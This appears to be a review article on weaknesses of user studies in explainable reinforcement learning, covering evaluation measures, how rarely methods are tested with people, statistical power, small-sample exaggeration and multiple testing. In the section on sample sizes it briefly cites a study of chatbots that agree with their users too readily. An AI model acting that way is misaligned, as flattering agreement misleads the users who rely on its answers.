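# Methodological weaknesses of user evaluations in explainable reinforcement learning

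## What does a user study of an explained agent measure?

Explainable reinforcement learning (explainable RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to make the behaviour of agents trained by reward understandable to people, such as a developer looking for a fault or an operator deciding whether to step in. Most such agents store what they have learned as numbers in a neural network, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons. To find out whether an explanation method helps, researchers can run a user study, in which they give people explanations and measure the participants' answers, behaviour or opinions.

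### Agents, rewards and explanations

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes the arcade game Ms Pac-Man as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent is the program that moves Ms Pac-Man through a maze. At each time step it receives a state, which here is an image showing the pellets, fruit and ghosts, and picks one of nine actions. It then receives a reward, a number that is positive when she eats a pellet or a piece of fruit and negative when a ghost catches her. The policy, often written π(s) = a, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

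The agent is trained to maximize the return, not just the next reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead counts for about 5.9 now. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier, such as a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so each output has a right answer, and each can be explained on its own. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent's decisions come in long, related runs, so an explanation generally has to cover several of them (the agent did A, B and C to avoid a penalty at Z). There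 are also usually no human-labelled data linking the agent's observations to its actions. For example, nobody has recorded that "left" is the correct move in a given corridor. Moving left may be good only because of a fruit eight steps further on, and only if the agent will play those steps well.

A person who asks "why left?" may want to know what in the image mattered, what the agent stands to gain, or what it is trying to do overall, and explanation methods differ in which of these they address. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influenced the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces one for the action "move right" in Ms Pac-Man, which highlights Ms Pac-Man and the pills along the right-hand path. A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly changed state in which the agent would have acted differently, such as a similar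 maze in which it would go left.

Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts, so the Q-value splits too: Q(s, a) = Q_pellets(s, a) + Q_ghosts(s, a). A viewer can then see that the agent is giving up pellets to avoid a ghost. A causal explanation traces a chain from the action, through the things it changes, to the reward.

Policy summaries are short selections of an agent's behaviour, usually video clips, chosen to convey its overall strategy rather than explain a single action. A common selection method, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), ranks states by the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), so that the clips show moments when a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's expected return. Written descriptions give reasons in sentences, using either templates or generated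 free text. Milani and colleagues warn that free text generated by imitating how people justify moves can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

### One study from start to finish

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a user study whose basic plan recurs throughout the field. The agent played a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and destroy their opponent's. This version had four actions and nine variables, including the number of supply depots and the number of enemy units destroyed. The researchers specified in advance which variables influence which, and estimated the strength of each influence from the agent's training experience. They generated explanations from the first and last links of the causal chain. For example,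 the explanation for why the agent did not build barracks was roughly that building a supply depot was more desirable, because the agent's goals were to have more depots and, ultimately, to destroy units and buildings.

The team recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, paid each $8.50 for about 40 minutes, and divided them evenly among four conditions.

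| Group | What the 30 participants saw | Mean prediction score (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Clips of the agent playing | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | Clips, plus statements that an action is likely to increase some variable | 8.97 |
| Causal | Clips, plus short causal chains from action to goal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | As above, with a finer-grained causal graph | 10.20 |

Each person saw only one condition, which makes this a between-subjects design. In a within-subject design, everyone goes through all the conditions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, people taught a robot how to handle a mug of coffee by answering its queries. Each participant did this with and without explanations, under two ways of generating the queries. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, so it needs fewer participants. But participants carry what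 they learn in one condition into the next, which is a problem when the study measures what they have learned about an agent.

A baseline is the condition that researchers compare an explanation with. Madumal and colleagues used two baselines, a group given no explanations and a group given relevant-variable explanations, which are an older type.

Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart, and those who failed a check could not continue. The rest watched five 15-second clips. In the groups with explanations, they could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, as often as they liked, and read the answer beside part of the graph. After each clip, participants filled in a satisfaction scale. They then watched eight new 10-second clips and, after each one, chose from a short list what the agent would do next. Four of the new clips used a causal chain from the earlier clips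 with different numbers, and four required participants to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0. Finally, all participants rated their trust in the agent.

The prediction score is an objective measure because it records what participants do. The ratings are subjective measures because they record participants' own judgments of whether the explanation was complete, detailed enough and satisfying, whether it helped them understand, and how reliable or safe they found the agent. *XRL-Bench* (2024) instead uses "objective" for quantities that a computer calculates without any participants, so a prediction test with people would count as subjective.

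The four groups' prediction scores differed significantly (p = 0.003). A p-value is the probability of finding differences at least this large if the conditions had no effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The detailed causal group's scores did not differ significantly from those of either baseline group.

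A p-value depends on both the number of participants and the size of the difference between groups. The effect size d measures only the size of the difference, and is calculated by dividing the difference between two group means by their standard deviation. Madumal and colleagues do not report d, but their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2.77 points. The 2.40-point advantage over no explanation is therefore d ≈ 0.87, and the 1.97-point advantage over relevant-variable explanations is d ≈ 0.71. By the usual rules of thumb, the first effect is large and the second is medium to large.

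The gain looks more modest when measured in correct predictions. The group without explanations got a little over four out of eight right, and the causal group about five and a half. A participant who answered "I don't know" all eight times would have scored 8, barely below the 8.53 mean of the group without explanations. But that group rarely gave this answer, and when the researchers rescored it as zero, the group's mean fell only to 8.47.

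The ratings followed a different pattern. People rated causal explanations higher than relevant-variable ones for completeness, detail and satisfaction, but compared with no explanation, only the advantage in detail was significant (p = 0.039). The causal group's ratings of understanding did not differ significantly from either baseline's, even though its predictions had improved. People who received relevant-variable explanations gave slightly lower average ratings on all four items than people who received none, but the gaps were only 0.07 to 0.27 on a five-point scale and may well be noise. It is also unclear what people without an explanation were rating when asked whether the explanation was satisfying.

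The study found no statistically significant difference on any trust item, which does not by itself show that there was no difference. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was perhaps not a trustworthy StarCraft player. They mention the second possibility only briefly, but it matters more than that suggests. If an agent plays badly, a good explanation should lower trust in it, so a flat or falling trust score would be little evidence against the explanation.

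So whether causal explanations "worked" here depends on the measure, and the measures don't always disagree in the same direction. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies from explainable AI in general and found positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding, nearly the reverse of the StarCraft result. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend collecting both kinds of measure for this reason in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A user who feels well informed but predicts the agent's behaviour badly may be worse off than one who had no explanation.

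### What the prediction score stands for

A user study might give participants two points for guessing a StarCraft agent's next move. Nobody needs to make such guesses outside a laboratory, so the score matters because it is supposed to stand for something else. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual vocabulary for this, distinguishing three levels of evaluation.

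Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users on real tasks. If the system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the researchers count the errors. A good baseline is an explanation written by another person. This type of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened task when experts have little time.

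Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, and lay participants can usually do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the system to give a different output. They might also predict the output from the input and the explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, and which is close to what the StarCraft participants did. An artificial task of this kind, standing in for the real use of an explanation, is a proxy task. (Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves reserve "proxy" for the level without people.)

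Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead calculate a formal property of the model, such as its sparsity, and take it as a sign that people would understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though they also accept it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

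Madumal and colleagues worked at two of these levels. Before recruiting anyone, they tested by computer how often their causal model could predict the agent's next action. In StarCraft, the best version was right 94.7 per cent of the time. The people who then received explanations from the causal model were right in about 68 per cent of their predictions. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the situations and answer options differed, but an accurate model clearly does not guarantee that people given its explanations will predict accurately. Nor do results on a simplified task automatically carry over to the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real task.

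Researchers have continued to use this design. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants in three groups again predicted the next action of StarCraft II agents. In November 2026, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to predict, in four trials, which move a decision tree built to imitate a Ms Pac-Man agent would choose, and then to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5.

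Every study of this type involves five design choices, any of which can change the result: the sample size, the baseline, the task, the domain and the participants. The StarCraft study had thirty people per group, a number that helps determine its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. It used no explanation and an older explanation as baselines, but not a placebo explanation, one that looks informative but adds nothing useful. The task was prediction, and the domain was a version of the game cut down to four actions. The participants were online workers who rated their StarCraft experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average. These choices also involve trade-offs. *CausalXRL* (2026), a recent study of causal explanations in a similar strategy game, recruited players with more than 1,000 hours of experience on average, but only eight of them.

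## How many explainable RL methods are tested with people?

About a quarter of explainable RL papers include a user study. This estimate comes from three reviews with different rules for selecting papers, so the table gives each review's rule beside its count.

| Review | Year | Which papers it covers | With a user study | Papers reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and Bednarz | 2021 | Full papers since 2014 that describe a way to explain an RL agent: 20 from keyword searches of four digital libraries, 5 from citations | 8 | 25 | 32% |
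| Milani and colleagues | 2022 | Published papers on single agents whose authors name explainability or interpretability as a goal: 49 chosen as representative from 92 candidates | 12 | 49 | 24% |
| Saulières | 2026 | Papers up to 2024 that propose or use an explainable RL method, from 12 earlier surveys, citations and Google Scholar | 55 | 238 | 23% |

The share seems to fall over time, but these figures can't establish a trend. The reviews overlap, since the 12 surveys that Saulières started from include Wells and Bednarz's and a later edition of Milani and colleagues'. They also differ in scope, and Saulières's, the broadest, includes some papers that nobody would expect to contain a user study. For example, in one group of 20 papers, on agents that break a task into sub-tasks, only 12 focus on interpretability. Without such papers, the 23 per cent would probably be somewhat higher.

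The counts of user-tested papers are also slightly uncertain. Wells and Bednarz count 17 of 25 papers as untested, which leaves eight, but they name nine with some form of user testing. Nine would be 36 per cent. Saulières gives 55 as both the number of papers with a user study and the number that compare their method with others, which may be a coincidence or a slip. These discrepancies are small, and the answer stays at roughly a quarter to a third.

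A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a user study. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites a review of explainable agents and robots by Anjomshoae and colleagues, in which 32 per cent of papers had no evaluation, 59 per cent had only an informal user study, and 9 per cent had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. The same literature could therefore be described as mostly tested or almost entirely untested, depending on whether informal studies are counted.

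### Where the figure of 0.7 per cent comes from

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a share more than thirty times smaller for explainable AI as a whole. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to design a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers, and then narrowed the results in four steps.

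1. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable", "understandable" or "transparent" within a word of "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "ML". After they removed reviews and papers not in English, 18,254 papers remained.
2. They kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase about testing with people. The phrase had to begin with "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed closely by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers.
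3. They read the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic, such as philosophical arguments and summaries of the field. This left 237.
4. Three people scored each paper on whether its authors had tested the explanation method with people. In 128 papers they had, and in 109 they had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7 per cent, but this counts the 18,001 papers that nobody read as untested. The phrases in step 2 include neither "user study" nor "participants", two of the most natural ways to describe an experiment with people. That step would exclude an abstract containing "a user study with 120 participants" unless it also contained a listed phrase, such as "user evaluation". The figure of 128 is therefore a minimum.

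Two other surveys suggest that the true number is a good deal higher. Rong and colleagues did include "user study" and "participant" among their keywords, and they had found their 97 papers by 2022. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers saliency maps alone and still draws on 68 user studies from 52 publications. If Suh and colleagues had found everything, work on saliency maps would amount to about two fifths of all the explainable AI papers ever tested with people. That is hard to believe when there are so many other kinds of explanation. (The collections don't match exactly, because Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers, among other things.)

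The denominator is also flawed because it can include any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, whether or not the paper proposes a way of explaining anything. Suh and colleagues accept that a refined search might leave a smaller set. A paper that uses only the term "explainable reinforcement learning", however, matches none of the terms in step 1. The 0.7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to explainable RL in particular.

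Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten tested papers, the share would rise only to 7 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the undercount could be more than tenfold. Nauta and colleagues surveyed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found user studies in roughly one in five (22 per cent, according to *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI*). Suh and colleagues would need about 4,000 tested papers, instead of 128, to reach that share. Nauta and colleagues' figure is also close to the three counts for explainable RL, and it is probably the better indication of how often researchers who propose an explanation method test it.

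Of the 237 papers that Suh and colleagues read and judged relevant, 46 per cent contained no test with people, although all of them had a phrase about human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. Some of these papers may not have claimed to test with people, since "user feedback" can also describe a system that takes suggestions from its users. Awareness of the problem does not seem to help much. Eleven of the 237 cited a well-known 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues that criticised explainable AI researchers for neglecting human evidence, and five of those eleven had no human evaluation.

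### What the existing tests look like

Suh and colleagues criticized many of the 128 evaluations they found. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether they had any connection to the authors. This last omission matters because a colleague may want the method to look good. Many papers relied on college students even where the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists, and some had only two or three domain experts.

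The questions were sometimes just as weak. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no. Others asked which of two explanations was more explainable, but the competing explanation contained grammatical errors or logical flaws, so almost any competent method would have won. Suh and colleagues don't say how many papers had each fault, so we can't tell from their account how common these faults are.

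Wells and Bednarz name nine explainable RL papers that tested their methods with people, with reported participant numbers ranging from 3 experts to 191 online workers. Three of the nine leave out basic details, such as where the participants came from, how many there were, or whether they knew anything about machine learning. Milani and colleagues object that some studies show only that people believe an explanation is useful, without checking that it is. Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, looked at work from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. The share of methods tested for this benefit, which is the usual motivation for them, must therefore be well below a quarter.

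### Why authors leave people out

These reviewers counted papers and did not ask authors for their reasons, so any explanation for the missing user studies is partly guesswork. One likely reason is expense. Fees for online participants can be low, and those in the StarCraft study totalled about $1,020. Labour costs more, because somebody has to design the tasks, build an interface, pilot it and analyse the answers, and a machine learning group may have nobody trained to do this. Doctors or pilots are also much harder to recruit than online workers. Universities generally require ethics approval for research with people, which adds paperwork and delay even when the risk to participants is slight.

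Publication norms probably matter at least as much. A third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few chosen examples, and leading conferences still accepted them. Suh and colleagues found that papers without human testing almost always report the algorithm's performance, sometimes with a few sample outputs. Authors facing deadlines have little reason to spend months on a study that reviewers don't demand.

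Suh and colleagues found that some authors claimed their method needed no human experiment because it was explainable by design. Others assumed their explanations were clear because they were short or in ordinary language, or relied on the fact that people had supplied the training data.

The argument from design matters especially in explainable RL because much of the field consists of methods for producing readable policies. Saulières lists 88 papers of this kind. In 54, the agent's policy itself takes a readable form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. In the other 34, the researchers keep the original neural network and build a readable imitation of it, called a surrogate.

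In 2018, Verma and colleagues developed a method called Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning. They trained a neural network to drive in a racing game, then searched through short programs, written in a simple special-purpose language, for one whose outputs stayed close to the network's. The resulting program steered more smoothly than the network but had slower lap times. They described it as human-readable source code, but Wells and Bednarz point out that Verma and colleagues had not tested how well users could understand it or whether it helped anyone find faults.

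Whether a program is readable depends on the reader. It is easier to read than a table of a million numbers, but a racing engineer who has never programmed may get nothing from it. Involving experts in the design makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts vastly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to create.

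### What computers can check and people can't

There is still a good case for evaluating explanations without people, because readers cannot see some of the faults in an explanation. This is a stronger reason than the expense of user studies.

Suppose a Ms Pac-Man agent turns left because of a quirk in the image, but the explanation attributes the turn to a nearby ghost. Participants might well find this clear, satisfying and reassuring, since they would have avoided the ghost too. Milani and colleagues warn about this kind of explanation, which can lead people to trust an agent more than they should. It would score well in a study that measured only satisfaction or trust.

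What the explanation lacks is fidelity, the degree to which it matches what the model really does. For a surrogate policy π̂ that imitates an original policy π, a simple fidelity score is the share of test states in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of test states where π̂(s) = π(s)) ÷ (number of test states)

A computer can calculate this over thousands of states, at almost no cost, and another laboratory can repeat the calculation exactly.

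Saliency maps need other checks, which can reveal differences between methods that participants could not discover by looking at the maps. Saulières describes an experiment in which Huber and colleagues compared five methods that make a map by disturbing parts of the image and recording how the agent's output changes. In one check, they replaced the layers of the agent's neural network with random values, one after another, and drew a new map each time. A map that depends on what the agent has learned should change a great deal when that learning is gone. All five methods passed to some degree, but the maps from one well-known method changed little. In the other check, they began with a scrambled image and restored its pixels in the order of importance given by the map. If the map is good, the agent should quickly return to its original choice.

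Researchers can run something like a practical test without human participants. Saulières also describes a test in which an agent played Connect Four seeing only the cells that an explanation method had marked as important. The more games the agent won, the more useful information the marked cells must have contained.

Researchers' own use of an explanation can also be evidence. Dethise and colleagues used simple visualisations to examine Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video. They found that it never selected certain bitrates, although nothing in the training data favoured the others. According to Wells and Bednarz, when one of the unused bitrates would have suited the connection, the agent switched between higher and lower ones instead. A user study with online workers would have added little to this finding, but it doesn't show that people who know less about the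 system could have made the same discovery.

High fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation good. An exact copy of the neural network would have perfect fidelity and explain nothing, so researchers also need to measure simplicity. Saulières summarises a proposal with four scores: the performance lost by using the surrogate, the simplicity of the surrogate, the number of elements in the explanation, and its stability. These measures are sensible, but they don't determine how to trade one against another. For example, a decision tree with 500 branches might match the agent 99 per cent of the time, while one with 10 branches might match it 90 per cent of the time. Which is better depends on who will read the tree and what they need it for.

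The score also depends on the test states. A surrogate learns from situations that the original agent encountered, and Milani and colleagues caution that it may not generalize to new ones. A high average can therefore hide poor agreement in the rare situations where an operator most needs an explanation.

A fidelity score doesn't measure what a person takes away from an explanation. Milani and colleagues argue that user studies are needed in particular to assess cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation demands) and relevancy (whether it gives a particular audience any insight).

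Demanding a new experiment for every paper would be wasteful. Doshi-Velez and Kim's view of calculated measures would let many researchers who produce decision trees or short programs rely on earlier studies with similar readers and tasks. But those studies have to be run first, and the 55 that Saulières counted are spread over saliency maps, policy summaries, reward decomposition, counterfactuals and many other techniques, leaving few for each.

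## Are the studies large enough to find the effects they look for?

Most explainable RL studies are large enough to find big effects but not modest ones. Many put between 10 and 30 people in each condition. A comparison between separate groups of that size has low statistical power for modest effects and will miss a real one at least half the time.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose researchers give explanations to one group of n people and nothing to another group of the same size. Even if the explanations do nothing, the two averages will differ a little, because the groups contain different people. The typical size of this chance difference, its standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.26 for groups of 30. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, and at the 5 per cent level the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant.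 For that to happen in 80 per cent of studies, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 80 per cent is a convention, and a study planned this way still has a one in five chance of missing a real effect. The table shows each effect as the number of extra correct predictions in the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues.

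| True effect (d) | Extra correct predictions out of 8 | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 175 | 350 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. With 30 people per group, the StarCraft study had about 80 per cent power to detect the advantage it found over the older type of explanation (d ≈ 0.71). But it had little chance of showing whether the detailed causal explanations were worse than the simpler ones, because groups of 30 detect a gap that small (d ≈ 0.25) only about one time in six.

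In a within-subject design, the formula becomes n ≈ 7.85/d², where d is now the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of chatbots that agree with their users too readily, used this design and needed 24 people to detect a d of 0.6. A design with two separate groups would need about 88 people in total to detect a d of 0.6.

Researchers can calculate the sample size they need before they recruit anyone. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational guide to AI explanations, calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions to detect a medium effect. It recruited 320 online participants at $6.10 each, for a total of just under $2,000. Adequate samples are therefore often affordable when the participants don't need special expertise.

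### A null result from 38 people

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested whether explanations help people work with an agent in real time. Participants played Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which a person and an agent share a kitchen, put onions in pots and serve the soup. At each time step, the agent's "Manager" policy chose one of twelve sub-tasks, such as placing an onion in a pot, and its "Worker" policy carried it out. The explanations were short sentences stating the Manager's current choice, given at most once every six seconds.

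The researchers aimed for 30 participants, partly because similar studies had used about that many and partly because recruitment was difficult. They expected large effects. They recruited 41 people from their local academic community and kept 38 after attention checks and other exclusions. Fourteen played without explanations, 14 read explanations at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them from a synthetic voice. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

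| | No explanation (14) | Text (14) | Audio (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per session (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The main comparison combined the text and audio groups. Their mean score was 114, against 125 for people without explanations, a difference of d = −0.51 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). A 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows how much this null result leaves open. The standard error of d is approximately

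√(1/14 + 1/24 + 0.51²/(2 × 38)) ≈ 0.34

so the interval is −0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.34, or from −1.18 to +0.16. In game points, this runs from a loss of about 25 to a gain of about 4.

The result is compatible with serious harm, no effect or a small benefit. It counts against a medium or large benefit to these players' scores, since +0.5 lies well outside the interval. But if explanations had truly shifted scores by half a standard deviation in either direction, a comparison of 14 people with 24 would have reached significance only about 30 per cent of the time.

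Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their study was underpowered for medium effects. They report 80 per cent power for effects of at least d = 0.86, but don't say what kind of test this assumes. For groups of 14 and 24, the smallest effect detectable with that power is about 0.97 in a two-sided test and 0.85 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Their figure therefore seems to assume a one-sided test, although the p-value they report is two-sided. But their figure for comparing text with audio, 1.12, fits neither calculation, so there may be another explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explainable AI outside reinforcement learning, reports its sensitivity more clearly. With about 50 people per condition, it had 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in a one-sided test.

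The power may have been even lower, because several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions. If a quarter of a group given explanations never takes them in, a true effect of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.38, and the number of people needed for the same power rises by nearly 80 per cent.

Players with explanations gained 9.3 points per session on average, compared with 4.6 for the others (d = 0.59, p = 0.087), and Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. However, if the game score is the average over four sessions, these rates imply that players with explanations rose from about 100 points to 128, while the others rose from about 118 to 132. Players with explanations would then have improved faster because they started further behind, perhaps distracted by the messages at first.

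A single participant may also have made a large difference to this trend. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Fernandes and Sardinha report an improvement of 5.39 points for the control group instead of 4.57, with d = 0.50 and p = 0.158 for the comparison between explained and unexplained players. The differences between the two versions are consistent with the later addition of one control participant whose score fell by about 6 points per session, which would have lowered the p-value from 0.158 to 0.087.

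### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In a comparison of 14 people with 24, an observed difference must be at least d = 0.68 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, the study can reach significance only by overestimating it more than twofold.

If the true effect is 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result about one time in seven, and those significant estimates would average about 0.85, nearly three times the true effect. With 175 people per group, significant estimates would average about 0.34. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It does the most damage when researchers publish or cite mainly their significant results, because averaging across those papers doesn't remove the error.

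A small sample can also mislead researchers planning the next study. Fernandes and Sardinha offer their observed effects as a baseline for planning larger experiments, but the 95 per cent interval around the improvement effect of 0.59 runs from about −0.08 to 1.26. A team that planned for an effect of 0.59 would recruit about 46 people per group. If the true effect were 0.3, the team would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter to users.

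Some large effects from small samples are unlikely to be due to chance, though. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested explanations of teams of agents that act independently, such as rescue robots. In one experiment, 20 people answered six questions with the new policy summaries and six with an older type. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old (d = 0.96). In another, 21 people answered questions about when agents would do a task, why they would not, and what they would do next, and the effects were between 2.16 and 2.96. With 21 people in a within-subject design, an effect of about 0.46 is already significant. These effects are far above that threshold, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for them. The choice of explanations to compare the new ones with is a more important issue.

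### Few questions and many outcomes

Statistical power depends on how many questions each participant answers, as well as on the number of participants. In the Ms Pac-Man study by Qian and colleagues, each participant made four predictions, so a person's score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Someone who would be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of scoring 100 per cent, and about an 8 per cent chance of scoring 25 per cent or less.

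Suppose people's long-run accuracy averages 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an explanation raises everyone's accuracy by 10 points. On a test with unlimited questions, the effect would be d = 1, and 16 people per group would be enough to detect it. On a four-question test, guessing and slips add so much noise that the effect shrinks to d ≈ 0.41, and each group needs about 94 people. With 16 questions, d is about 0.67 and each group needs about 35 people. Lengthening the test often costs less than recruiting more participants, although tired participants may answer carelessly.

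A short test also covers few situations. An explanation might help with the four Ms Pac-Man states in the test but fail in others, and recruiting more people to answer the same four questions would not reveal this.

Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so the analysis must allow for this when participants answer several questions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked participants to correct an agent moving around a grid and then judge whether the updated agent was better. They analysed data from 280 people in four groups, making this one of the larger explainable RL studies. When an update had made the agent worse, participants judged correctly 72.7 per cent of the time if they saw the old and new agents in a situation chosen to expose their differences, and 42.0 per cent of the time if they saw both agents replay the original situation.

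Solomon and colleagues report a Mann–Whitney U statistic of 24,771 for the overall accuracy of these two groups. This statistic counts pairs of scores, one from each group, so with one score per person in groups of 73 and 62, it could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526. They therefore seem to have pooled repeated answers as if each came from a different person. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For three answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4. The reported p-value of 0.003 is probably too small, but the finding might well survive a correction.

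Testing many outcomes raises the opposite risk of finding effects that aren't there. Fernandes and Sardinha compared their three groups on 13 subscales from two questionnaires about the agent. If explanations affected none of the subscales and the subscales were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 per cent. The chance would be somewhat lower if the subscales were related. To prevent this, Fernandes and Sardinha used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/13 ≈ 0.0038.

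People who heard the explanations felt a weaker bond with the agent than the other groups did (p = 0.003), and this was the one result that passed the correction for multiple testing. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a speaking agent sounds like a partner making commitments, while the Manager policy can change its choice at the next time step. The correction did not cover the scores, improvement rates or six workload scales. Including them would lower the threshold to about 0.0024, and the result would no longer pass. But a second test, which allows for the audio group's unusually similar ratings, gave p < 0.001, and the reported statistics imply a value of about 0.0002. The result is therefore unlikely to be a false positive caused by testing many outcomes.

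Other reasons for caution are that only ten people heard the voice, its quality varied between browsers, and the estimated gap of 1.42 points from the silent agent may be exaggerated. The conference version also reports no significant effects on any of these questionnaires. The full version describes how the researchers adapted and scored one of them, but doesn't explain why the result changed. A replication with more people and one standard voice would be more useful than any further correction.

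Correcting for many tests also reduces power. With a threshold of 0.0038, detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 112 people per group instead of 63, so the null results on the other 12 subscales are weak evidence that there was no effect. Without a correction, a lone positive result is hard to interpret. In the first experiment by Boggess and colleagues, participants rated the summaries on seven qualities, and only completeness differed significantly (p ≤ 0.04). Seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Rong and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned sample size before collecting data. This makes it harder to present the only significant outcome as the one they had planned to test.

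### How large the studies are

The table lists seven experiments from six papers. The last column gives the smallest effect that each experiment could detect with 80 per cent power in a two-sided test of one numerical score, with no correction for multiple tests. The calculation allows for small samples, so the values are slightly higher than those from the simple formula.

| Study | People | Design | Questions or rounds per person | Detectable d |
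|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, 2019 | 120 | Four groups of 30 | 8 predictions | 0.74 |
| Solomon and colleagues, 2025 | 280 | Four groups of 62–76 | 5 rounds | 0.49 |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026 | 38 | Groups of 14, 14 and 10 | 4 sessions | 0.97 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026 (summaries) | 20 | Within-subject | 6 per method | 0.66 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026 (explanations) | 21 | Within-subject | 6 per method | 0.64 |
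| Qian and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | No comparison group reported | 4 predictions | – |
| *CausalXRL*, 2026 | 8 | Within-subject | Apparently 1 per condition | 1.2 |

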